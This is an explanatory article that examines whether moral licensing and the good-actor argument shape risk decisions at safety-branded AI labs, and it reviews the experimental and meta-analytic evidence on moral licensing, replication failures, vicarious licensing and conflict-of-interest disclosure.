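# Moral licensing and the "someone worse would build it" argument at safety-focused AI labs

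## What are moral licensing and the good-actor argument?

Moral licensing is a proposed psychological effect in which people who have done good, or who see themselves as good, become more willing to do something questionable. The good-actor argument is that building a dangerous technology is justified because a less careful developer would otherwise lead. Both ideas are relevant to a few AI companies whose leaders think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm but build it anyway, presenting safety as what sets them apart. Critics of these safety-branded labs suspect that believing oneself the responsible party makes risky choices easier to accept.

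Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, come up often. OpenAI, now best known for ChatGPT, introduced itself in 2015 as a non-profit that hoped to become an institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in 2021. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, and Vox reported in 2023 that they said they left to build a "safety-first" company.

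### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, describe people who gain confidence from their past good behavior and then do things they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or looking immoral. In *I’m, like, a very smart person*, the philosopher DiPaolo (2021) gives the example of Donna, who gave to charity last month. This month she would like to spend the money on herself and wonders whether that would be selfish.

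She can excuse the purchase in two ways. She might think that it's selfish, but that she earned a bit of selfishness by giving last month. This is licensing by moral credits, which Merritt and colleagues compare to a bank account where good deeds build up a balance that bad deeds draw down. Or she might think that giving last month shows she's clearly a generous person, and that a generous person buying herself something isn't being selfish at all. This is licensing by moral credentials, in which the good record changes how the later act looks.

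The two versions predict different things. If Donna is using up credits, she should judge the purchase as harshly as anyone else would, feel somewhat worse about herself afterwards, and eventually run out of credits. If she is relying on credentials, she should judge the purchase more kindly and feel no worse for it, and she could keep making such purchases as long as her record seems to explain them. Merritt and colleagues admitted that most of the data available in 2010 fitted either version. They guessed that both occur, that credentials matter most when the good deed and the doubtful one belong to the same domain and the doubtful one is open to interpretation, and that credits cover unrelated misdeeds.

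If that guess is right, credentials are the form of moral licensing to watch for at an AI lab, because a record of safety research and a decision to train a more dangerous model belong to the same domain, and it is rarely obvious whether such a decision is reckless or prudent. Unlike the other form, credentials also have no built-in limit.

Moral licensing may also come from a good deed that a person has only planned. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) treats this as a separate effect, prospective licensing, and cites an experiment in which people who had said they planned to give blood were then more likely to express racist attitudes. This variant matters for organisations whose claim to goodness rests largely on what they intend to do later. However, *Revisiting moral licensing*, a Peer Community In recommendation of a planned replication, describes the moral licensing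 literature as mixed and subject to substantial publication bias (journals print positive results more readily than null ones).

### Hypocrisy, motivated reasoning and moral disengagement

People often use "licensing" loosely for any case of good people behaving badly, so it helps to mark it off from its neighbours.

Hypocrisy is a gap between what someone preaches and what they do, and the charge usually comes from an observer. Licensing happens in the person acting, who may never have preached anything. The two can have opposite effects. Merritt and colleagues report an experiment by Effron and Monin in which participants read about an executive's suspect conduct, such as promoting five white employees and passing over two Black ones. Participants judged him less harshly if he had a good record, unless the transgression was blatant and in the same domain as his good work. In that case they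 saw him as a hypocrite, and the record no longer helped him.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants. Unlike moral licensing, it doesn't require a past good deed. At an AI company, the obvious motive is money. Joe Carlsmith, explaining in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job there, said he would try to stay financially comfortable with the company's shares losing value, but conceded "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Someone in that position could reason badly about risk without thinking herself especially virtuous. DiPaolo similarly distinguishes licensing from rationalization. A rationalizer cites reasons that didn't move her, whereas a self-licenser acts because she believes her record permits it. He grants that the two are hard to tell apart in practice and that one can turn into the other.

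Moral disengagement is the broadest of these ideas. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) used the term for the ways people switch off the self-condemnation that normally restrains them, such as using euphemisms, spreading responsibility around, or comparing themselves with somebody worse. A record of good behaviour can help but isn't required. His account of comparison closely resembles the "someone worse would build it" argument. He argued that people who justify violence on utilitarian grounds judge the peaceful options ineffective, compare their own conduct with what an adversary threatens to do, and conclude that the harm they cause will prevent more suffering than it creates. He added that preferring the violent option often biases how people judge the gravity of the threat. Bandura was writing about war and atrocity, so the resemblance proves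 nothing about AI companies, and some comparisons with a worse adversary are correct.

### The argument in premises

Put in the mouth of a lab, the good-actor argument runs:

1. Someone will build this technology whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. Our joining adds less risk than our care removes.
4. So we should build it.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, states the good-actor argument in one conditional sentence and calls it "a calculated bet". That description is fair, because any one of the premises could turn out false even if the others hold.

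The inevitability premise, that someone will build the technology anyway, is a claim about other people's plans. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about rivalry between nations, points out that if other actors, such as China, do not plan to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what most humans can) quickly, there is no urgent need to race them to it. The premise also doesn't specify when the technology will be built. A newcomer who brings the date forward by several years has changed something important, even if the technology would have been built eventually.

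Outsiders are badly placed to check a lab's claim that it is more careful than its competitors. Saunders, the author of *Principles for the AGI Race*, spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which worked on how to control systems smarter than their makers. He thinks some Western labs would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who feared that Anthropic's plan came down to "we are the good guys". He didn't think such a plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting the leadership, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of the people who ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud.

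The net-risk premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a lab can be as careful as it believes it is and still increase the overall risk by entering the field. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that speed is worth more to a company when it has rivals to beat, so companies in a race can be expected to invest less in responsible development than they would without one. A new lab increases that pressure on every company, including itself.

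*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate the effects of racing. In its calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule binding them all, and total risk rises as labs join. These numbers depend heavily on the labs' assumed sensitivity to competition, which was fitted so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. But they do illustrate the added risk that a newcomer's care has to outweigh.

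### Where licensing could enter

A good record has no bearing on whether a rival will build the technology, so licensing has little influence on belief in the inevitability premise, though motivated reasoning may have a lot. The other two premises are about whoever is making the argument, so a favourable self-image can take the place of evidence without their noticing.

DiPaolo uses the term "epistemic self-licensing" for treating one's good qualities as a reason to be less careful in one's thinking. He imagines a scientist who declines to anonymise job applications because he believes his training has made him objective. The scientist is trained, but he can still be biased, and by trusting his training he skips the precaution that would have caught the bias. DiPaolo also describes people who stop inquiring too early because they feel they have already done the thinking.

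The same pattern could easily occur at a lab. Founders who gave up good positions over safety have real evidence that they care about it. Their sacrifice is weak evidence about how their models will behave, and even weaker evidence about how competitors will respond to their arrival. If they treat it as settling those questions too, moral licensing has led them to skip the two premises that most needed checking.

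Licensing could also work much later, after the company exists. Saunders's definition of racing illustrates this. Alice takes an action that would be bad, judged by its consequences for everyone other than her. She does so because it improves her chance of beating Bob, her winning is better for the world than his, and she thinks that gain outweighs the harm.

The definition leaves X open. X could be founding the company, raising the next round of money, training the next model, or releasing it before the testers are satisfied. The calculation has to be redone each time, since a lab with a rival one month behind is in quite a different position from a lab with a two-year lead. A licensed lab would skip the calculation. Its people would have decided at the founding that they were the careful ones, and would see each later decision in that light. DiPaolo calls this mistake overextension, which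 means applying a credential that does permit some acts to others that it doesn't cover. Because credentials, unlike credits, don't run down with use, nothing in the psychology would stop the overextension.

Saunders gives the Manhattan Project as an example. A physicist might have joined to stop Hitler from having the bomb. That reason no longer applied once it was clear that Hitler would not get one, and Joseph Rotblat resigned. The project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Saunders wants people in a race to write down beforehand what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in who the adversary is, and to keep checking whether it has happened.

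It's far from certain that licensing enters at either point, because a good record can also lead people to keep behaving well. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the experiments, concludes that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how a good deed expresses their values, and tend to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. A later act that blatantly threatens a cherished identity is hard to license. The review also cautions that many of the studies lacked a baseline group, which makes it difficult to say which effect they found. In another review, Effron and Conway argue that licensing is most likely when people take their good behaviour to show merely that they aren't immoral, and less likely when they take it to show that morality is central to who they are.

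On that reading, an engineer who has organised her life around AI safety may be less prone to moral licensing than one who recently took a safety course. So the theory doesn't straightforwardly predict that the most safety-minded lab will be the most reckless.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Even if someone showed that moral licensing leads a lab's staff to believe they are careful, it would not follow that they are careless. A surgeon can believe out of pure vanity that she is the best in the hospital and be right. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer whether a belief is true solely from its origin.

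In DiPaolo's analysis, a licence is accurate when the person has the credentials and they make the difference she thinks they make. If an expert keeps her view because she knows much more than the person who disagrees with her, she is licensing herself and is right to do so.

The psychology can give outsiders a reason to put less weight on testimony. If a lab's founders would believe they were the careful ones whether or not they were, their belief is very weak evidence, and outsiders have to look at rivals, safeguards and decisions instead. The same discount applies to critics, because a person who has built a career or a friendship group around distrust of AI companies also has a self-image to protect.

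The good-actor argument raises three separate questions. Soundness concerns whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, which depends on facts about competitors, safeguards and risk. Permissibility concerns whether one may act on the argument even if the facts are as the lab believes. Someone could accept every premise and still hold that it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Psychological effect concerns how the argument changes the people who hold it, and in particular whether it makes the next risk easier to take. A lab's staff could slowly become careless because of a sound case for starting the lab, or stay careful despite a bad one.

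## Does doing good make people behave worse afterwards?

Most of the evidence on moral licensing comes from short experiments. Participants do, recall or imagine something good, and then get an opportunity to behave well or badly. Researchers compare them with a control group that skipped the good deed. Psychologists call it licensing if the participants behave worse than the control group, and moral consistency if they behave better. Early experiments found strong licensing, but later, larger ones mostly haven't. The best remaining evidence for the effect concerns people who know they are being watched.

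### The founding experiments

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, reported three experiments. In the first, participants who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were then more willing than other participants to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, participants who could first choose a woman or an African American for a job that suited no group in particular were later more likely to reject a candidate from that same group for a job stereotypically suited to the majority. In the third, participants with established credentials as unprejudiced were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even to an audience that didn't know about those credentials.

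Favouring a man for one particular job can have an innocent explanation, which leaves room for moral credentials to work.

The other founding study, *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009), deals more directly with self-image. It proposed that people weigh their sense of moral worth against what they give up by doing good, so someone who already feels good about herself sees less need to make the sacrifice. According to National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat*, the 46 students in the first experiment believed they had signed up for research on handwriting. Each copied out nine words, which were positive for one group (such as "caring" and "generous"), negative for another (such as "greedy" and "selfish") and neutral for a control group (such as "book" and "keys"). The students then wrote a story about themselves using all nine words, did a filler task, and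 were asked for a small donation to a charity of their choice.

Students who had described themselves in positive words gave one fifth as much as those who had used negative words. This is the result people usually cite, but it doesn't isolate licensing. Positive words may have made students less generous, or negative words may have made them more generous, an effect psychologists call moral cleansing. Only a comparison with the neutral group can separate these explanations, and the evidence from that comparison was much weaker. The difference in donations between the positive and neutral groups was d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium). With 14 to 17 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 1.35, so the data were compatible with both no licensing effect and a very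 large one.

### What happened when others repeated them

In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) reran the original questionnaire on larger samples. They first gave it to 105 students at a Dutch university, who could pledge up to €10 or name another amount. Donations didn't differ between the groups. They then gave 150 more students the writing task, followed by the dilemma from Sachdeva's third experiment, in which participants imagine managing a factory and say how often they would run its costly pollution filters, given that the industry has agreed to run them 60% of the time. The groups' answers didn't differ here either.

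Those two samples were large enough to detect an effect as big as the original, but could have missed a smaller one. The team therefore recruited 940 Americans online, enough for a 95% chance of detecting d = 0.26. People who wrote about their good traits gave about as much as the neutral group and ran the filters about as often. People who wrote about their bad traits gave more than both other groups, so the study found moral cleansing but not licensing. Pooling the two original experiments with the three replications, Blanken and colleagues estimated the licensing effect at d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

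However, between 44% and 56% of participants in each replication dodged the instructions by writing about somebody else or denying that the words applied to them. Excluding these participants didn't produce licensing either, but a task that half the participants evade is not a good way to make people feel virtuous. The failed replications are therefore stronger evidence against the writing task than against licensing in general. The same words have also produced different results across studies, including licensing, consistency and no effect. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that Aquino and colleagues used the task in 2009 and found that writing about one's moral traits made people more helpful.

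Monin and Miller's result has held up somewhat better. Many Labs 3, a project in which laboratories at many sites ran the same set of studies, repeated their experiment with 3,134 participants and found a licensing effect, but at d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Xiao and colleagues (2024) later ran a registered report, for which reviewers approve the plan before anyone sees data. They found "no support for a consistent moral credential effect", as quoted in the replication database FORRT's entry on *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*.

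Replicators tend to pick famous studies, which may not be typical. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing: An Empirical Audit and Review*, got around this by drawing studies at random from the literature. They looked for experiments that could run online, preregistered every method and analysis, and recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original researchers had. Each replicator worked with a second person who checked the materials and the analysis. They ended up with 25 findings to compare:

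| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of them only marginally significant. Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that the median original study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found when they repeated it. If the replications measured these effects accurately, luck can hardly explain why 73% of the original findings supported licensing. Selective publication and flexible analysis are more likely explanations.

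The replications' estimates of the effect size could still be wrong. All of the replications took place online, and some materials may be outdated, because a statement about race from 2011 can mean something different to a participant a decade later.

### The average effect, and how much to subtract

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. With an effect of that size, the typical person who had done something good went on to behave worse than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The review also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, and warned that researchers needed far more participants. The average study had about 81, and a study of that size, split into two groups, would detect a true effect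 of 0.31 less than a third of the time.

Two years later, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found nearly the same average, d = 0.32, across 106 effects. Their new contribution was to compare cultures. They reasoned that licensing draws on a person's moral self-image, so it should be larger where morality is more central to identity, and they predicted more of it in the United States than in Germany. North American samples did show larger effects. But the survey figures they cited rank Thais above Americans both on the importance of religion and on teaching children to be unselfish. By the same reasoning, licensing should be largest in Southeast Asia, but the samples from there showed consistency instead.

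In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) found only one independent study behind that result, because several of the Southeast Asian "effects" were multiple measurements on the same people. They also found that the dataset listed an effect of about 0.5 twice, as 3.2 and as 3.5. Those values were too high because the original experimenters had mislabelled a standard error as a standard deviation. After Kuper and Bott corrected such errors and merged the overlapping entries, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

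The average still did not account for unpublished studies. Kuper and Bott estimated their influence in two ways and got different answers.

One method, PET-PEESE, uses the fact that small studies are imprecise. If every study reached the dataset whatever its result, small ones would scatter widely around the same average as large ones. If disappointing small studies stay in the drawer, the small ones that remain will show inflated effects. PET-PEESE fits a straight line through the data, predicting each study's effect from its standard error (a measure of imprecision). The line Kuper and Bott obtained was roughly:

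effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 20 people in each of two groups has a standard error of about 0.32, so the line predicts an effect of 0.38. With 200 people in each group, the predicted effect falls to about 0.09. Extending the line to a standard error of zero, which would mean a perfectly precise study, gives the corrected estimate of d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

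The other method, the three-parameter selection model, is based on whether too few results are statistically non-significant, rather than on sample size as such. It estimates the average true effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to reach the dataset compared with a significant one. In the best-fitting combination, the average effect was d = 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

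The two methods disagree because they look for different signs of publication bias, and each can mislead. PET-PEESE assumes that publication bias explains the whole link between small samples and large effects. It would overcorrect if researchers had correctly predicted which effects would be large and recruited fewer participants to study them. Kuper and Bott doubted that anyone in this field could have predicted this, since the conditions that make licensing stronger were largely unknown, but they conceded that the method may overcorrect. The selection model's estimate depends on which results are counted as publishable. Kuper and Bott used the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. When they loosened it to include results that narrowly missed significance, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or lower. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that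 0.18 is somewhat high.

Both intervals include the range from 0.06 to 0.16, which contains the 0.15 from Many Labs 3. If licensing were a single effect of roughly constant size, it would be sensible to guess that the true average is in that range.

Doing good probably makes people behave worse afterwards only in some cases. Ferguson and colleagues objected that earlier averages covered only experiments by researchers who had predicted this effect, called licensing, and left out very similar experiments by researchers who expected people to stay consistent with their earlier good behaviour. They combined both kinds, which gave 217 effects from 31,242 participants. Licensing appeared reliably only where experimenters measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating, with an average of g = 0.25 (the difference between groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples). It did not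 appear reliably where they measured a reduction in good behaviour, such as smaller donations.

Donnelly's replications fit that pattern, but there are too few to confirm it. The two licensing findings that replicated concerned dishonest income reporting and immoral actions, while the five replications that found consistency concerned charitable giving and the environment. As evidence against the pattern, Urban and colleagues (2019) failed to reproduce a well-known result in which people who had chosen environmentally friendly products then cheated more.

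### Who is watching

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, the most informative analysis so far, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether people license themselves to protect their self-image or their reputation. If a good deed leads people to behave worse by reassuring them that they are good, the effect should be just as strong when they are alone, but if it does so by showing others that they are good, the effect should appear mainly when someone is watching.

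The meta-analysis covered 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, including 67 unpublished effects. Two trained coders rated how closely others had watched the participants in each study. Participants counted as unobserved if they were alone in a room or answering online, partly observed if they sat in a classroom with others, and explicitly observed if they answered the experimenter directly. The descriptions were detailed enough to rate 119 of the effects.

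| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average (g) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues made the correction by averaging 36 statistical models, giving more weight to those that fitted better, so that they didn't have to choose between methods like the two that had disagreed in 2019. The models made different assumptions about whether licensing exists, whether its size varies between studies, and what form publication bias takes. For explicitly observed participants, the data were about nine times as probable if licensing exists as if it doesn't. For unobserved participants, the summary table gives odds of about nine to one against licensing, while the text gives about three to one. Either way, there is little sign of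 licensing in people who think nobody can see them.

Rotella and colleagues suggest that an audience can make people behave worse after a good deed, even though people generally behave better when watched, because keeping a good reputation takes less effort than building one. A participant who faces the experimenter with no record has every reason to make a good impression. One who has just done something admirable in front of the same experimenter has already made a good impression, and can ease off a little without looking bad. This difference between the two participants appears only when someone is watching, and neither has to be conscious of it. The explanation doesn't extend to serious wrongdoing such as car theft, which Rotella and colleagues say they don't expect charity donors to take up.

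If they are right, a known record of good behaviour matters more than a private conviction of being good. This is relevant to people who run a company with a public reputation for safety.

This result is uncertain. The 11 effects from experiments where participants were explicitly observed come from 546 people, under 3% of the participants whose studies the coders could rate. That is about 50 people per effect, and studies that small tend to overestimate effects. The experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience, so those with one may differ from the rest in some other way. After correction, the interval around 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and with other starting assumptions the estimate falls as low as 0.22.

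In its favour, the 11 results are unusually consistent for this literature. Observation also still predicted larger effects when Rotella and colleagues controlled for whether a study was published and whether it took place online. They found more licensing in person (0.30) than online (0.09), but didn't correct either figure for publication bias.

Rotella and colleagues suggest that licensing so often fails to replicate because psychologists have moved from laboratories to online surveys. This would explain Donnelly's results, but it explains less well those of the Dutch students, who did Sachdeva's task on paper in a laboratory, as the American students had. The Dutch students sat at separate desks or in cubicles, so they may not have felt watched either, but then it is unclear why the American students would have.

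Self-image could also explain licensing. Monin and Miller's third experiment, where the audience didn't know about the good record, is direct evidence for it, but Kuper and Bott's dataset lists only 21 participants for that comparison. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive. They point out that there's no reason to expect people to reflect on their character after every good deed. Licensing through self-image might need a prompt, and small effects did appear when experimenters asked people to imagine a good deed or say they intended one.

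The same analysis gives little support to Merritt and colleagues' guess that credentials work best within a single domain and on ambiguous acts. Rotella and colleagues found about as much licensing across domains (0.23) as within one (0.17), and no reliable difference between ambiguous and unambiguous acts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the coders may have judged ambiguity differently from the participants.

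### When people stay consistent instead

Psychologists have proposed several conditions under which a good deed leads to more good deeds. Donnelly and colleagues list the main ones and the experiments behind them.

One factor is the cost of the good deed. Gneezy and colleagues (2012) found licensing after good deeds that cost the participant nothing, and consistency after costly ones. Plausibly, people learn something about themselves from a sacrifice that they don't learn from a free gesture. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a preregistered study from 2026, found that participants cheated more when a charity also benefited, and that this mattered more than having a dishonest partner. The researchers think the good cause served as a pretext for cheating. That is closer to an excuse for the act itself than to a licence earned beforehand, and the experiment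 doesn't show whether a costly deed would have kept the participants honest.

Moral licensing also depends on how people interpret what they did. Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) found that people who saw a good deed as progress towards a moral goal tended to license themselves afterwards, while those who saw it as a sign of commitment to the goal stayed consistent. People who feel they have made progress can take a break, as a dieter might after a good week, but seeing a deed as a sign of commitment doesn't give them that feeling.

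The third factor is distance in time, and its evidence has replicated worst. Conway and Peetz (2012) reported licensing when people recalled recent good deeds and consistency when they recalled distant ones. Rotella and Barclay (2020) tried to reproduce the licensing result and found the reverse. People who remembered doing something good gave more to charity than people who remembered something neutral or bad. Donnelly's team repeated two of Rotella and Barclay's studies and also found consistency. So recalling a good deed may encourage generosity whether or not the deed is recent.

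Testing any of these conditions takes many more participants than showing that licensing exists, because the experimenter has to show that licensing is larger in one group than in another. Most of the original studies were too small even to show that it exists. Donnelly and colleagues therefore advise researchers to establish one reliable demonstration of licensing before looking for its limits.

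The strongest evidence for consistency comes from a separate line of research on the "foot in the door", in which experimenters make a small request that most people grant, then a larger one. Foss and Dempsey (1979), for instance, found that people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who hadn't received the smaller request. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.44 toward consistency across foot-in-the-door experiments with charitable or helpful requests, which is larger than their figure for licensing.

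The foot-in-the-door experiments needn't contradict the evidence for licensing, because they invite people to do more good, whereas licensing shows up mainly when people have a chance to do something bad. The same person could become a more dependable donor and slightly less honest about their taxes. Ferguson and colleagues say that no current theory readily explains the pattern.

Researchers have begun to vary conditions that older experiments did not. Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026), in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, still describe the evidence as mixed. They note that some experimenters let participants choose to do something questionable, while others assign them a moral situation, and their own experiment compares the two approaches. *The Price of Conscience*, a panel study of charitable giving presented in August 2026, points out that the evidence comes mainly from short-term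 experiments. Researchers therefore know very little about whether a licence can last for years.

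## Does licensing work through group membership, disclosure or comparison with someone worse?

An AI lab employee can feel good about things other than her own good deeds. She can take pride in founders who gave up good positions over safety, point out that the company warns the public about its products, or note that it could be far more reckless. Researchers have tested whether such things license bad behaviour, and have also looked for licensing in companies. The experiments on disclosure have the strongest results, although licensing may not explain them.

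### The worse thing one could have done

Suppose two white managers each give a fair review, one to a white employee and the other to a Black employee. The manager who reviewed the Black employee had an opportunity to be racist and didn't take it, so she may feel she has shown that she isn't prejudiced, even though both managers only did their jobs.

Effron, Miller and Monin (2012) proposed in *Inventing racist roads not taken* that thinking about worse things they could have done can license people to behave worse. Across three experiments, white participants who could point to a racist alternative to what they had done felt they had more evidence of their own virtue, expressed less racial sensitivity, and were more likely to state preferences about jobs and money that favoured white people over Black people.

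Three more experiments tested whether people invent such alternatives when they need them. The experimenters made some white participants worry that they might be racist, then asked about a task they had done earlier. These participants remembered more opportunities to be racist than the others did. They overestimated how many Black people they had encountered in the task and exaggerated how stereotypically Black particular individuals had looked. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (2024), a review Effron co-wrote, describes this as part of a wider habit of imagining whatever alternatives justify the moral judgments people already prefer.

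People can misremember how many faces they have just seen, so they can certainly misjudge what a rival company will do next year. One would therefore expect a lab's staff to describe their competitors as more reckless after somebody criticises the lab. The experiments didn't test this, because the worse act was always something the participant could have done. The equivalent thought at a lab is "We could have released this model without testing it", which implies that the speaker showed some restraint. Experiments on the replacement excuse more directly test the thought "Someone else would have released it without testing", which doesn't imply any restraint by the speaker.

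The effect may also be limited to people who already wanted to do the questionable thing. In his doctoral thesis, *The immoral road not taken* (2011), Effron reported that a racist alternative made participants more likely to prefer hiring white people only if they already had relatively prejudiced attitudes. Similarly, thinking about unhealthy things they could have eaten led people to eat more of an unhealthy food only if they didn't usually restrain their eating. These results suggest that licensing lets people act on an existing inclination but doesn't create one, so at a lab it would matter most for people who were already eager to build the next model. However, effects that appear only in a subgroup are often flukes, so two of them in one thesis aren't conclusive.

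The hiring decision was also hypothetical, as Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch point out, so nobody gained or lost a job. Dieting research shows the same pattern in an area unrelated to race. *The unhealthy road not taken* (Effron, Monin and Miller, 2013) found that dieters who reflected on unhealthy alternatives to their past behaviour expressed weaker intentions to pursue their weight-loss goals. But this study comes from the same group of researchers, so it is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

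This kind of licence isn't necessarily harmful. Medical Xpress' *Rewriting personal history by inventing racist roads not taken* (2012) raises the possibility that people who feel secure about not being racist can talk about race more frankly. Similarly, engineers who feel secure about their commitment to safety might find it easier to admit that a precaution isn't worth taking.

### A colleague's good record

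People may draw moral licence from the good deeds of others in their group as well as from their own. In *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011), Kouchaki reported five studies in which people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes when members of their group had already behaved in an unprejudiced way. This could matter at a large AI lab, where most employees didn't found the lab and many gave up nothing to join, so they would have few good deeds of their own to draw on.

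Five successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of five studies had an even chance of detecting a real effect, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. Such a run suggests either that the studies were well powered or that disappointing results went unreported, but licensing studies from that period were usually small.

Some later support comes from research on environmental behaviour. Meijers and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Close Others’ Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?*, predicted that people would license themselves with the environmentally friendly behaviour of those close to them, but not with that of other people. Taken together, their studies supported vicarious licensing but not vicarious cleansing, in which someone does good to make up for another person's bad behaviour.

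If that asymmetry is real, employees of a close-knit company would feel better about themselves because of their colleagues' integrity without feeling any need to compensate for their colleagues' mistakes. The importance of closeness also suggests that the licence would be stronger in a small lab where people know the founders than in one with thousands of staff.

Belonging to a group may lower people's standards even when they have no record of good behavior to excuse it. In his doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain reviews experiments in which groups cooperated with each other much less than individuals did. He infers that advisers who see themselves as separate from the uninformed public, or above it, may give more self-interested advice. He didn't test this, and he calls his evidence plausible but not indisputable. If he is right, an insular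 lab could become careless of outsiders for reasons unrelated to moral licensing.

### Warning people first

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. But in their 2005 article *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict can make a professional's advice worse.

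In the experiment Cain describes, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, the experimenters disclosed to the estimator how the adviser was paid, in large bold type under the suggestion. Every adviser also gave a private best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the experimenters could see how far the advice departed from the adviser's belief.

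In the coin experiment, students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers and estimators had much better information this time. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

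| | Adviser gains from accuracy, disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: advice minus adviser's own estimate | $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

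In both experiments, advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when they had to disclose it. In the house experiment, estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice more, but not enough, and earned over a third less than estimators who saw no disclosure. The corresponding loss in the coin experiment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

These samples were also small. The house comparison involves 77 advisers, and the reported averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about d = 0.45 (95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.9).

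One explanation for why advisers exaggerated more is moral licensing: they felt less guilty about misleading someone who "has been warned". Here the adviser has mainly shifted some responsibility to the listener, whereas the usual licence comes from having built up a good record. The other explanation is strategic, since an adviser who expects the estimator to discount her suggestion can offset the discount by suggesting a higher number, even if she feels just as guilty. Both explanations predict the pattern in the table, so neither experiment can separate them.

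Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined the two mechanisms in further studies and concluded that both can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, instead found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. They measured how advisers expected their audience to react so that they could distinguish strategic responses from moral ones. The advisers did not expect a drastic reaction and didn't think disclosure made deception more acceptable.

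Advisers in the house experiment also didn't come to believe their own advice. Their private estimates averaged about $203,000 whether or not they had a conflict to disclose. So if disclosure licenses people, it seems to make them more willing to knowingly mislead others. The usual worry about safety-branded labs is instead that their staff sincerely underestimate the risks they take.

In a direct replication of the house experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. Disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates in the replication, but when the data were combined with the original data, disclosure still lost estimators money. Another experiment, on financial advice, found neither licensing nor strategic exaggeration, and disclosure harmed the adviser rather than the client.

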